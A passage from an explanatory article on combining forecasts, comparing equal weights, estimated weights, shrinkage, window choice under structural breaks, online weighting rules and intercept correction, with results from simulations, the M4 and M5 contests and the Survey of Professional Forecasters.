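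In one set of simulations the best weight was 0.25, so equal weights were clearly wrong, but the test detected this less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. In another set, the best weight was slightly different from one half. The table shows how often each test detected the difference, using squared error.

| Observations | Standard test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 15% |
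| 2,000 | 1.1% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 1.0% | 65% |

The standard test did not improve with more data. Frazier and colleagues trace this to the usual two-step procedure of fitting the base models first and then estimating the weights with those models fixed. The standard test does not account for this procedure, so it uses the wrong threshold. In their theory, the test can reliably detect only weight differences that shrink more slowly than one over the fourth root of the sample size. Halving the smallest detectable difference therefore takes about sixteen times as much data.

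Their argument explains why researchers so rarely find convincing evidence in favour of estimated weights. It doesn't explain why equal weights often have the lower error, because a weak test doesn't change the errors. To explain that, we still need estimation error and the small gains possible from unequal weights. A finding of "no significant difference" on a few dozen forecasts is very weak evidence either way.

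Frazier and colleagues also propose estimating the models and the weights in one step. Each model can then be fitted to cover what the others forecast badly, rather than to forecast well alone. They combined two models of daily S&P 500 returns, estimated on data from 1990–2004 and tested on data from 2005–2019. The average log score, where higher is better, was 3.3481 for equal weights, 3.3459 for weights estimated in two steps and 3.3596 for the joint estimate. The tests gave strong evidence that the joint estimate beat both alternatives, but no evidence that the two-step weights beat equal ones.

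That comparison used 3,783 days of data for estimation. Joint estimation requires control over every model's parameters, so it can't be used with surveys or purchased forecasts. It also removes the separate validation block that protects against overfitting. With five years of monthly data, joint estimation could easily make the problem worse.

### Limiting how far the weights can move

A simpler remedy is to keep estimated weights close to equal unless the evidence is strong. A first step is to require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. In the one-observation table, this constraint reduced the extra error from least squares from infinite to 64%.

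Capping the weights helps more. With one held-out error and two equally accurate, independent models, keeping inverse-squared-error weights between 0.25 and 0.75 reduces the expected squared error from 50% above the optimum to 20% above it. The cap does little harm unless the models differ greatly in accuracy. If one model has four times the other's error variance, the ideal weight on the better model is 0.8, and a weight of 0.75 gives an expected squared error less than 2% above the optimum. If it has nine times the variance, the ideal weight is 0.9 and the cap raises the expected squared error by 25%, though a forecaster should probably drop a model that bad. Researchers combining COVID-19 forecasts have also used caps.

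*Shrinkage* moves every estimated weight part of the way towards equal weights:

$$w_{\text{shrunk}}=\tfrac{1}{n}+\lambda\left(w-\tfrac{1}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of models. With $\lambda=0$ the weights are equal, and with $\lambda=1$ they are the original estimates.

Moving only halfway from equal weights to the estimated weights works better than it might seem, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best weights. Halving the move cuts the loss from estimation error to a quarter. If the estimates are right on average, it also cuts the loss from using equal weights to a quarter. For two independent models and four held-out errors, halfway weights have an MSE 5% above the optimum when the models are equally accurate, 9% when one has twice the error variance of the other, and 24% when it has four times. In all three cases, their MSE is close to or better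 than that of the better of equal and fully estimated weights, and in the second case they beat both.

The best $\lambda$ is roughly

$$\frac{\text{loss from equal weights}}{\text{loss from equal weights}+\text{estimation cost}}.$$

If one model has twice the error variance of the other, this is about 0.4 with four held-out errors and 0.6 with twelve. The forecaster doesn't know the true ratio, so the formula is only a guide, but it shows that the weights should stay closer to equal when the block is short or the models look similar.

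### When more forecasts make stacking worse

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, compared several of these approaches on data from M5, a contest to forecast daily Walmart sales. They combined the 28-day forecasts of the top 5 to 50 teams for 154 series. They computed the weights on the first 21 days, the held-out block, and tested the combined forecasts on the last seven.

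One method was *stacking*, here a regression of the actual values on the teams' forecasts, with a ridge penalty to discourage large coefficients. The weights could be negative and didn't have to sum to one. *Common-correlation weights* use the optimal-weight formula with the same error correlation for every pair of teams, so there is only one correlation to estimate.

The researchers' own method, the *regularised ensemble*, uses the current forecasts as well as past errors. In its simplest version, it chooses non-negative weights summing to one that minimise

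$$\sum_i w_i^2\,(f_i-\bar f)^2+\lambda\sum_i (w_i-s_i)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is team $i$'s current forecast, $\bar f$ is the simple average and $s_i$ is the team's common-correlation weight. The first term reduces the weight of forecasts far from the average. The second keeps the weights close to those based on past errors, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps them closer. Su and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on earlier days and averaged the forecasts from six versions of the method.

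The table shows the error relative to that of a forecast that repeats the previous day's sales, based on root mean squared errors.

| Method | 5 teams | 10 teams | 15 teams | 20 teams | 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised ensemble | 0.340 | 0.337 | 0.335 | 0.339 | 0.345 |
| Common-correlation weights | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.343 | 0.345 | 0.352 |
| Inverse squared error | 0.347 | 0.352 | 0.348 | 0.351 | 0.361 |
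| Simple average | 0.348 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| Best team on earlier days | 0.381 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.390 | 0.387 |
| Stacking | 0.430 | 0.560 | 0.935 | 2.314 | 0.788 |

Stacking was already the worst combination with five teams, and with 20 its error was more than six times that of the simple average. With 20 teams, it had to estimate about as many weights as there were held-out days, so it could fit those days almost perfectly with large weights of opposite sign. With 50 teams, many different sets of weights fit the 21 days, and the ridge penalty favours small ones. This probably explains why stacking did better than with 20 teams, though its error was still more than double the simple average's.

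The other methods did much better against equal weights. Inverse-squared-error weights beat the simple average for every number of teams, although by less than 2%. Common-correlation weights were slightly worse than the simple average with five teams and 4% better with 50. Su and colleagues also estimated every correlation separately, which did significantly worse than assuming a common one. That supports Smith and Wallis's advice, although one shared correlation may be worth estimating. Least squares with shrinkage also did worse than common-correlation weights, so shrinkage does not always make up for very noisy initial estimates.

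The choice of teams probably helped the simple average. Su and colleagues picked them from the contest's final ranking, which covered the same 28 days, so the smaller pools contained no really bad teams. As they added lower-ranked teams, the simple average got worse and the advantage of weighting grew, as Qian and colleagues' argument about screening implies.

Su and colleagues then used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to 2025, where forecasters join and leave over time and each test quarter had only the previous 16 quarters of history. Inverse-squared-error weights beat the simple average by 4% on unemployment but did worse by 0.3% on GDP growth and by nearly 4% on inflation. Common-correlation weights did worse than the simple average on all three variables, while the regularised ensemble beat it on all three by between 2.5% and 6%. Since weights based only on past errors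 did poorly, much of the ensemble's gain probably came from giving less weight to forecasts far from the rest.

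## How far back should the weights look when the series is changing?

When a series is changing, a longer validation block makes the weights less noisy but also includes errors from conditions that no longer hold. Whether those old errors mislead the forecaster depends on what has changed.

### Which changes call for new weights

If a series becomes harder to forecast and every model's errors double, the old weights are still right. All the error variances and covariances rise fourfold, and this common factor cancels out of the optimal-weight formula. Inverse-error weights don't change either, because they depend only on the ratios between the models' errors.

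They are also still right if every model starts to miss by the same extra amount. Take two models with uncorrelated errors and error variances of 100 and 144, so that the best weight on the first is 0.59. If the level of the series drops and both forecasts are now 20 too high, 0.59 is still the best weight, as in the earlier example of two models with the same bias. But inverse-squared-error weights change, because the MSEs rise to 500 and 544, and the weight on the first model falls to 0.52.

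A forecaster needs new weights only when the models' errors change relative to one another. This often happens because only some models adapt to a break. A model that repeats last month's value recovers from a drop in level within a month, while a model built around a long-run average keeps forecasting too high. Hendry and Clements (2002) point out in *Pooling of Forecasts* that a simple model can look redundant before a break and then overtake the more elaborate one. They therefore see no general case for dropping a model just because it has been redundant so far.

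### Two models that swap places

Let model A have an error variance of 100 and model B 400, with independent errors that average zero. At a structural break they swap. The forecaster uses inverse-squared-error weights computed from the last $v$ monthly errors. Once $k$ errors from after the break are in the window, $v-k$ old ones remain. If each squared error equals its average, the weight on A is

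$$\frac{400(v-k)+100k}{500v}=0.8-0.6\,\frac{k}{v}.$$

This falls to one half when $k=v/2$, so the weights favour the wrong model for about half the length of the window, or about six months with a 12-month window. Forecasts made $h$ months ahead take longer to score, which adds another $h-1$ months, so at a three-month horizon the weights favour the wrong model for about eight months.

The cost has a simple form. Let $f$ be the share of the window that comes from before the break. The weight on A is then $0.2+0.6f$, and the combination's MSE works out as

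$$80+180f^2.$$

| Errors since the break in a 12-month window | Weight on A | MSE of the combination | MSE of equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 260 | 125 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 181 | 125 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 125 | 125 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 91 | 125 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 80 | 125 |

Over the first year after the break, the estimated weights have an average MSE of 148. They do better than equal weights from about the seventh forecast, but they need about 18 months to make up for the early losses.

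### When the ranking keeps reversing

If the models swap places again before those 18 months are up, the forecaster never recovers the losses. The next table gives the average MSE when the models swap at regular intervals, leaving out the effect of chance on the weights.

| Weights from | Swap every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months | Every 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 months | 136 | 108 | 94 | 87 |
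| Last 12 months | 125 | 148 | 114 | 97 |
| Last 24 months | 125 | 125 | 144 | 112 |
| Average of the three sets of weights | 123 | 118 | 109 | 95 |
| Equal weights | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |

The worst window in this table is as long as the time between swaps. When the ranking reverses, this window holds only errors from the previous regime, and by the time it holds only errors from the current one, the ranking reverses again. A window twice that long always holds equal amounts of both regimes, so it gives equal weights, which does no harm but makes estimating them pointless.

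The four-month window looks best in most columns only because the table leaves out the effect of chance. When the models' ranking is settled, chance adds about 17 to the MSE for a four-month window, 5 for a 12-month window and 2 for a 24-month window. With chance included, the four-month window still beats the 12-month one if the models swap ranks every two years, with an MSE of roughly 111 against 119. If they swap every four years, the 12-month window is slightly better.

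Forecasters rarely know how long the current ranking will last, so it makes sense to average over several windows. In the table, the average of the three sets of weights is never the best choice by much, but it is the only estimated option that beats equal weights in every column. It is also about as noisy as the 12-month window alone. When the models swap every six months, its advantage is so small that random variation would probably cancel it.

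Yang and Lucas (2022), in *DMS, AE, DAA*, average over windows differently. They weight each model by the share of recent days on which it had the lowest loss over a window ending that day. A model that ranked first on 15 of 60 days would get a weight of 0.25. They applied the method to stock indices and judged it by the returns of trading strategies, which are only indirect evidence about forecast errors.

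### Discounting old errors

A window counts an error fully until the day it drops out, while Bates and Granger's discounting lets it fade. If each squared error counts $\delta$ times as much as the next month's, with $\delta$ below one, the discounted errors are worth about

$$\frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}$$

equally weighted ones, so a $\delta$ of 0.846 is about as noisy as a 12-month window. After the swap, however, the discounted weights favour the wrong model for only about four months instead of six. The total extra squared error from the break is 634, compared with 813 for the window. Old errors never disappear completely, but after a year they have only 13% of the total weight.

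So discounting handles this break somewhat better for the same amount of noise. The forecaster still has to choose $\delta$, which is the same problem as choosing $v$. Wang and colleagues cite Timmermann's warning that both methods make the weights more variable and work quite poorly when the process is stable.

### When to keep errors from before a break

Even a forecaster who knows the date of a break shouldn't always discard the data from before it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that it can be optimal to include some of those data when fitting a regression model. The older data bias the estimates but reduce their variance. The paper's result concerns fitting a model, but the same trade-off applies to estimating weights.

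For example, suppose model B had 1.5 times model A's error variance before the break and they are equally accurate after it, with independent errors throughout. Two months after the break, using only the two new errors per model would raise the expected MSE a third above that of the best weights, by the formula for short blocks. Adding the 12 errors from before the break moves the weight on A to about 0.59 instead of 0.50. That bias adds 3% to the expected MSE and random error in the estimated weights adds about 7%, for a total of 10%, so the old errors are well worth keeping. They would do far more harm if the break had reversed a four-to-one ratio of error variances.

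Pooling related series also makes a short window more informative. If 50 products go through the same break, two months give 100 squared errors per model, though the same events affect many of them. If the squared errors of any two products in the same month have a correlation of $c$, then $N$ products are worth

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}$$

independent ones. With 50 products and a correlation of 0.2, that is 4.6, so two months are worth about nine errors. Pooling also assumes that the break changed the models' ranking in the same way for every product.

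The weights can also pool errors across horizons. For a forecast $k$ days ahead, one of Yang and Lucas's loss functions adds up the errors of all the forecasts for the same day made one to $k$ days ahead. The shorter-horizon forecasts use more recent information, so the total reacts sooner to a change in a model's accuracy. The total could favor the wrong model when the best model one day ahead is not the best $k$ days ahead.

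### What simulations of breaks found

Hendry and Clements simulated an outcome that was the sum of two variables, $w$ and $z$, plus noise. They fitted two models to 20 observations, one using only $w$ and the other only $z$. The average of $z$ then shifted when the forecast was made. The table gives the MSE over 50,000 repetitions when $w$ and $z$ had a correlation of 0.75.

| Size of the shift, in standard deviations of $z$ | Model using $z$ | Model using $w$ | Equal weights | Optimal-weight formula | Inverse squared error |
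|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 2.52 | 1.64 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 6.50 | 4.64 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

Without a shift, estimated weights were slightly better than equal ones. With a shift of two standard deviations, inverse-squared-error weights had almost twice the MSE of equal weights, even though the model using $w$ was more accurate throughout. That model didn't account for the shift and forecast too low. The model using $z$ overadjusted and forecast too high, because in its training data a high $z$ usually came with a high $w$. The two errors were almost the same size, so equal weights largely cancelled them, while weights estimated before the shift did not.

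This result depends on the correlation. When Hendry and Clements changed it to −0.75 and shifted $z$ by one standard deviation, both models forecast too low. Equal weights then gave an MSE of 1.94, worse than the better model's 1.64 and the optimal-weight formula's 1.49. Hendry and Clements also computed the weights from in-sample errors, so no choice of window in this experiment could have made the weights reflect the break.

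They also argue that a model may have a good recent record simply because no break has hit it yet. Estimated weights then favour that model, and when a break does hit it later, the combination does worse than the simple average.

Qian and colleagues tested window lengths on simulated series of 150 observations. Each value depended on the previous four values through observation 50, the previous two through observation 100, and only the previous one after that. They combined six autoregressive models, which used one to six past values, and scored the combinations on the last 100 observations. The table gives the MSE relative to the simple average.

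| Errors used for the weights | Inverse squared error | AFTER | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past errors | 1.005 | 1.047 | 1.026 |
| Last 40 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 1.060 |
| Last 20 | 0.980 | 0.952 | 1.64 |

In Qian and colleagues' tests, every method did worse than equal weights when it used all past errors. AFTER, the exponential weighting scheme, went from 5% worse than equal weights to 5% better when the window was shortened to 20 observations. The same change made linear regression, which had to estimate six weights from those 20 observations, much worse, although the estimate of its error relative to equal weights (1.64) has a standard error of 0.42. A short window therefore suits rules that change the weights only a little after each error. Even for those rules the gains were small, and the tests included no window shorter than 20.

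### Letting the weights follow a model of change

A forecaster can model how the weights change over time instead of choosing a window. In *Structural change and the combination of forecasts*, Diebold and Pauly (1987) let the weights in a combining regression follow a smooth curve over time or vary randomly. Wang and colleagues report that in their numerical examples this helped substantially when the forecasts' behaviour changed. Terui and van Dijk later let each weight follow a random walk, so it moves in small, unpredictable steps.

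Some weights may instead need to switch between a few recurring states. *The combination of forecasts using changing weights* (1994) used regressions whose weights jump or move smoothly from one set to another. These regressions gave smaller squared errors on new data in two examples, in some cases much smaller. Two examples are limited evidence, however, and each extra state adds another set of weights to estimate.

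Aiolfi and Timmermann proposed a more cautious approach in 2006. According to Wang and colleagues, they sorted models into groups by past performance, averaged the forecasts within each group, and estimated weights only for the groups. Small changes in rank within a group therefore have no effect.

Old conditions can also come back, and a model that was useful then may become useful again. Johnsen, Bøhn and colleagues (2024), in *Recency-Weighted Temporally-Segmented Ensemble for Time-Series Modeling*, divide the history into equal segments and train one model on each. At every forecast origin, they set the weights by constrained least squares on recent observations, so the pool keeps models trained on old data even though the weights are estimated only on new data. On two years of data from two Norwegian water treatment plants, the ensemble's MSE was 10–70% lower than that of one model trained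 on everything. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of recent weighting from that of splitting up the training data.

### Online weighting

Online learning, a branch of machine learning, studies forecasters who update their weights after every outcome. The standard rule multiplies each model's weight by a factor that shrinks with its latest loss, and then rescales the weights to sum to one:

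$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{j,t}}}.$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss of model $i$ at time $t$, such as its squared error, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights react. If the weights start out equal, this gives the same result as exponential weights computed from each model's total loss so far.

The rule comes with a guarantee about *regret*, which is the combination's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Suppose all forecasts and outcomes lie within a range of width $B$, and $\eta$ is at most $1/(2B^2)$. Then $e^{-\eta\,\ell}$ is a concave function of the forecast, so its value for the combined forecast is at least the weighted average of its values for the $n$ models. Multiplying these inequalities over all periods gives

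$$e^{-\eta L_c}\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}\;\ge\;\frac1n\,e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}},$$

where $L$ stands for total loss. Taking logarithms,

$$L_c\le L_{\text{best}}+\frac{\ln n}{\eta}.$$

This argument doesn't require the series to be stable, so the bound holds through any number of breaks. But it is very loose on short series. With ten models and a range of 100, the regret can be as high as 46,000. That averages less than 5 per forecast over 10,000 hourly forecasts, but 384 per forecast over ten years of monthly forecasts, which makes the bound useless if the models' MSEs are around 100.

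The guarantee also compares the combination with a single model over the whole period, and when the models swap places, no single model is good throughout. In the earlier example, if model A was ahead of model B for 60 months before the break, its total loss by then is 18,000 lower on average. B makes up only 300 a month after the break, so A keeps the larger weight for another 60 months even though B is now the better model.

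The fixed-share rule, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998, deals with this by never letting a weight get too small. After each update, every model gives up a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, and the forecaster divides the total equally:

$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,w_i+\frac{\alpha}{n}.$$

With two models and $\alpha=0.02$, neither weight can fall below 0.01. If $\eta$ is 0.001 and each month's losses equal their averages, B's weight passes one half about ten months after the break instead of 60. But an $\eta$ this large meets the guarantee's condition only if forecasts and outcomes stay within a range of about 22, and model errors with a standard deviation of 20 would soon exceed that range.

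For a small enough $\eta$, fixed share has a regret bound against the best *sequence* of models. If that sequence switches $m$ times in $T$ periods, the regret is at most

$$\frac1\eta\left[\ln n+m\ln\frac{n}{\alpha}+(T-1-m)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

The middle term is the extra loss from the switches, and the last is what allowing for them adds. A larger $\alpha$ reduces the loss from each switch but increases the loss in every quiet period. Choosing a window length involves the same tradeoff.

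### When the scores arrive late

These rules assume that each loss is known before the next forecast, which isn't true when forecasting more than one step ahead. For forecasts $h$ steps ahead, one way to keep the guarantee is to run $h$ separate sets of weights and use each for every $h$-th forecast. The loss from a set's last forecast is then known before that set is used again, but each set is updated using only its own forecasts, and the bound on total regret becomes $h$ times as large.

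Kim and colleagues faced this delay when they combined an existing forecast with two corrected versions of it, one with a fixed correction and one that kept learning from new errors. No scores are available at the start, so they set the first weights by running the updates on held-out data. Across 28 pairings of a dataset with a forecasting model, the combination ranged from 0.15% less accurate than the original forecast to 11.5% more accurate. By comparison, a correction fitted once on held-out data and applied at full strength improved accuracy by 7.5% on one dataset and worsened it by 5.2% on another.

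Kim and colleagues describe these figures as measured results, not consequences of the regret bound. They also found that the versions being combined must change little during the delay, since otherwise the scores would belong to forecasters that no longer exist, and that the series must be long enough to learn the weights from.

### Correcting the combined forecast

All these methods shift weight between models, which doesn't help when every model errs in the same direction. Kim and colleagues' corrected versions follow an older practice in economics called *intercept correction*, in which the forecaster adds recent errors to the next forecast.

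Hendry and Clements use an index of output from Britain's gas, electricity and water industries as an example, another series that Bates and Granger had used. A straight-line trend forecast too low every year from 1961 to 1965, while an exponential trend tended to forecast too high. The sum of squared errors was 263 for the straight line, 84 for the exponential and 79 for a combination with 16% of the weight on the straight line. When Hendry and Clements corrected each forecast by adding the average of that method's past errors, the sum for the exponential trend alone fell to 77, and mixing in the corrected straight line increased it. The gain from combining had come from offsetting biases, which the correction removed directly.

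The correction that Liu and Vasnev applied to the airline forecasts works on the combined forecast instead of its components. In general form it is

$$f^{\text{corrected}}_{t+1}=f_{c,t+1}+\gamma\,e_{c,t},$$

with a correction factor $\gamma$ of about one half. If successive combined errors have a correlation of $\phi$, this multiplies the MSE by

$$1+\gamma^2-2\gamma\phi.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ the multiplier is $1.25-\phi$, so the correction helps if the correlation is above 0.25 and raises the MSE by a quarter if the correlation is zero. It also helps after a lasting shift in level. If the shift leaves all the models too high by the same amount every month, adding half the last error halves the bias. When the errors are otherwise uncorrelated, this lowers the MSE once the bias exceeds about 0.6 of their standard deviation.

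On the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1969 to 2025, leaving out 2020–2022, the best fixed factor cut the root mean squared error one quarter ahead by about 15% for unemployment, GDP and industrial production. The reduction shrank to 7% at two quarters, 3–5% at three and 1–3% at four, and the best factor for these variables fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. The correction helps less at longer horizons because a forecast for four quarters ahead can use only an error from at least four quarters earlier, which is only weakly correlated with the new error. Inflation forecasts improved by 3% at most.

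The one-quarter results also have a timing problem. The correction needs the error for the current quarter, but that quarter's outcome isn't known when the survey takes place. Liu and Vasnev tried two substitutes. One replaces the missing outcome with the forecasters' own estimate for the current quarter. The other uses the latest known error, which is one quarter older. The table gives the root mean squared error relative to the uncorrected average, using a factor of 0.5, with and without 2020–2022.

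| | Previous error, not yet known | Estimate of the previous error | Latest known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| GDP | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Inflation | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

With only the information available at the time, the half correction made all four forecasts worse. With the estimated error, it improved only the unemployment forecast. Smaller correction factors avoided most of the harm but brought almost no improvement. The method is therefore much better suited to series whose outcomes are known before the next forecast, such as many daily sales figures, than to this survey.

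A single extreme event can also carry over into the next forecast. When Liu and Vasnev included the pandemic years, the half correction raised the root mean squared error for unemployment by 16%, even though they treated the previous error as known.

Where that error is known, correcting it can improve accuracy far more than weighting the forecasts. Liu and Vasnev combined six regular forecasters of unemployment and scored them from 2006 to 2019. Estimated optimal weights had an MSE 3% above that of the simple average. The half correction cut the MSE of the simple average by 49%, and optimal weights with correction had an MSE 41% below that of the uncorrected average. Correcting each forecaster separately before averaging raised the MSE by 21%, probably because it required estimating many corrections instead of one.

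Breaks are also a problem for the correction, because the persistence of the errors can change. Liu and Vasnev simulated two models over 120 months and changed the correlation between each model's successive errors halfway through. They compared a fixed factor of 0.5 with a factor estimated from all past errors. The table gives the MSE after the break, relative to that of the uncorrected average.

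| Correlation of successive errors, before → after | Fixed factor, first 12 months | Estimated factor, first 12 months | Fixed factor, later months | Estimated factor, later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls: 0.8 and 0.6 → 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Rises: 0.2 and 0.1 → 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Falls for one model: 0.8 and 0.6 → 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

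Both corrections helped a great deal when persistence rose but did harm when it fell for both models. The harm continued because the new errors had too little persistence to exploit. The estimated factor, which still relied on errors from before the break, did worse than the fixed one after every break. In the year after persistence fell, it raised the MSE by 35%, compared with 14% for the fixed factor.

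## Do ensembles weighted on recent errors win across many series?

Most of the comparisons between equal and estimated weights so far used simulations or a few economic series. In tests on thousands of series, using one set of estimated weights for all the series in a dataset usually beats equal weights, but most methods that estimate separate weights for each series do not.

### Two entries in the M4 competition

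Two of the top five entries in the M4 contest of 2018 weighted standard statistical models by their recent errors. Pawlikowski and Chorowska (2018), in *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models*, describe the one that came third. They refitted each model at the last few origins of a series and forecast one step ahead from each. They then averaged the model's percentage errors and, for most series, made its weight proportional to one over the square of that average. The number of origins depended on the frequency of the data:

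| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origins used for the weights | 3 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 24 |
| Steps to forecast | 6 | 8 | 18 | 13 | 14 | 48 |

The same weights applied to every step, so a monthly forecast 18 steps ahead relied on ten one-step errors per model.

For one quarterly series, the pool included the Theta method, which combines a straight-line trend with exponential smoothing. Theta's errors at the eight forecast origins ranged from 0.1% to 1.3% and averaged 0.735%, so its weight before rescaling was 1/0.00735², or about 18,500. A model with an average error of 1% would have had a weight of 10,000.

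The yearly series gave only three errors per model. According to the earlier formula for short blocks, weights based on so few errors would raise the MSE by about 25% for two equally accurate models with independent errors. The real loss was probably much smaller, because statistical models fitted to the same series tend to make similar errors.

Pawlikowski and Chorowska also tried the simplest form of leave-last-out validation, forecasting a single window of several steps from one origin. They found it "significantly less accurate" than collecting one-step errors from several origins. In most cases, using fewer origins than steps in the forecast horizon did not meaningfully change accuracy, and the choice of error measure made no noticeable difference.

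The weights were only part of this entry. Pawlikowski and Chorowska sorted the series into 13 classes by frequency, trend and seasonality, and chose a pool of models for each class. They started with every model, removed them one at a time, starting with the worst, and put a model back if the combination's average error on held-out data rose without it. A model that just repeats the last value often stayed in the pool, even though it was often the least accurate on its own. For roughly 90% of the daily series they didn't use the weights, because the series looked random enough to forecast with the last value.

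A simpler entry came fifth for both point forecasts and intervals. Fiorucci and Louzada (2020), in *GROEC*, combined only the Theta method, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, with weights from a rolling-origin evaluation. A contest ranks complete entries, so we can't tell from either result how the same models would have done with equal weights.

### One set of weights for a whole dataset

Bosch and colleagues compared 33 combination methods that all used the same 11 base models. The base models were three statistical methods, five deep learning models, two models built from decision trees, and Chronos-Bolt, a neural network trained in advance on many other series. The 50 datasets contained about 90,000 series, with forecast horizons from 8 to 168 steps. They kept the last stretch of each series for the test and estimated the weights on the five windows before it.

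They scored point forecasts with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and probabilistic forecasts with the scaled quantile loss, which scores nine quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. The table gives the best method of each type, with its error relative to the median of the 11 base forecasts, averaged over the 50 datasets.

| Method | Scaled quantile loss | MASE |
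|---|---|---|
| Median of the base forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best single model on the validation windows | 1.001 | 1.026 |
| Weights based on each model's own error | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| Greedy ensemble selection | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| Linear stacking | 0.947 | 0.975 |
| Nonlinear stacking | 1.011 | 1.033 |
| Best single combination method on the last window | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 0.954 |

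Linear stacking estimates all the weights jointly, as least squares does, and in the best versions the weights were positive and summed to one. Nonlinear stacking trains decision trees or a neural network to predict the outcome from the base forecasts. Multi-layer stacking combines the forecasts of 14 combination methods. It trains the methods on the first four windows, weights them by greedy selection on the fifth, and then retrains them on all five.

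Greedy selection and linear stacking reduced the quantile loss by about 5% and MASE by 2.5%. Multi-layer stacking did best on both measures, but its quantile loss was only 0.2% better than linear stacking's, and it typically took 12 minutes to train instead of 11 seconds. Of the eight methods, multi-layer stacking had the lowest quantile loss on 20 of the 50 datasets and the lowest MASE on 17. The plain median had the lowest MASE on seven datasets, more than greedy selection and linear stacking did.

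The table is slightly biased towards linear stacking. Bosch and colleagues tested 18 linear versions but only two simple averages, the mean and the median, and reported the version of each type with the best average rank on the test data. The best of 18 will look better than the best of two partly by luck. But greedy selection did nearly as well with only three versions, which differed just in the number of rounds, so luck can't explain most of the gain.

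The gain depended heavily on the base models. When the researchers removed the five most accurate ones, greedy selection's advantage over the median on the quantile loss fell from 4.8% to 1.0%, and linear stacking's fell from 5.3% to 2.2%. Much of the benefit of weighting had therefore come from favouring a few strong models in a mixed pool. But multi-layer stacking kept its advantage of about 5%. Picking a single model became 6% worse than the median.

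### Why sharing makes the weights reliable

The best linear version for point forecasts used one weight per model for an entire dataset, so it had only 11 weights to estimate. The monthly M4 data provided about 2.9 million errors per model for estimating them (32,436 series × 18 steps × five windows). The smallest number, 960 per model, came from a dataset of eight hourly electricity series with a horizon of 24.

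The earlier formula for least-squares weights that sum to one shows how much this matters. With 11 models and independent errors, the expected MSE on new data exceeds the best possible MSE by the following amounts:

| Data used for the weights | Errors per model | Extra MSE |
|---|---|---|
| One series, one window of 24 steps | 24 | 77% |
| One series, five windows | 120 | 9% |
| Eight series, five windows | 960 | 1% |

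But errors from related series are correlated. If 960 errors carry only as much information as 96 independent ones, the added error from estimating the weights rises from 1% to 12%. Requiring non-negative weights reduces it.

Sharing weights across series also has a drawback, because a model that is good on average may be bad for a particular series. Bosch and colleagues tried some linear versions with separate weights for each series, but the best linear versions for both kinds of forecast shared weights across all series and steps. For probabilistic forecasts, the best version used separate weights for each quantile.

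### One validation window or five

Bosch and colleagues repeated the comparison with one to five validation windows. With two windows, multi-layer stacking was already the most accurate method, followed by linear stacking. Nonlinear stacking gained the most from extra windows, as expected for a method with many more parameters to estimate.

Picking a single model worked best when the models were scored on only the latest window. Bosch and colleagues take this as a sign that older data are less representative of the test period. Another possible reason is that they forecast the test period with the models they had fitted for the latest window, without refitting them. Only the scores from that window were for the exact models used in the test period, since the earlier scores were for versions fitted to less data.

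In most of these datasets, one window also held far more data than a short validation block. For the monthly M4 series, a single window contains about 584,000 errors per model. The result is therefore weak evidence that a company with one series should choose its model from the last 12 months alone.

### Separate weights for every series

Cerqueira and Torgo found much less benefit from weighting. They published their study in 2025 but had released a version in 2023, so it predates many newer forecasting models. They used 3,568 hourly, half-hourly, daily and weekly series and combined 30 models for each. Every rule they tested, except equal weights, based a series' weights only on the models' past errors on that series.

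Of eight rules compared with equal weights, only two had a lower error on the median series over forecasts of up to 18 steps. They were windowing, which weights each model by its average error over the last 50 observations, and arbitrating, which trains a second model for each base model to predict the size of its next error and gives more weight to the base models with small predicted errors.

Five of the eight rules beat equal weights on the typical series when forecasting one step ahead, but only two did at 18 steps ahead. The typical differences were small, roughly 2% or less in either direction. Exponential weights and the fixed-share rule, which is meant for changing series, were among the worst in the average rankings. So was picking the model with the lowest recent error, which matches the poor results for picking a single model in Bosch and colleagues' comparison.

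### Why the two studies disagree

| | Bosch and colleagues | Cerqueira and Torgo |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind each set of weights | Up to 32,436 series, five windows | One series |
| Base models | 11 of very different kinds | 30 regressions on the same five past values |
| Screening before combining | None | Worst quarter removed |
| Horizon | 8 to 168 steps | 1 to 18 steps |
| Simple benchmark | Median | Mean |

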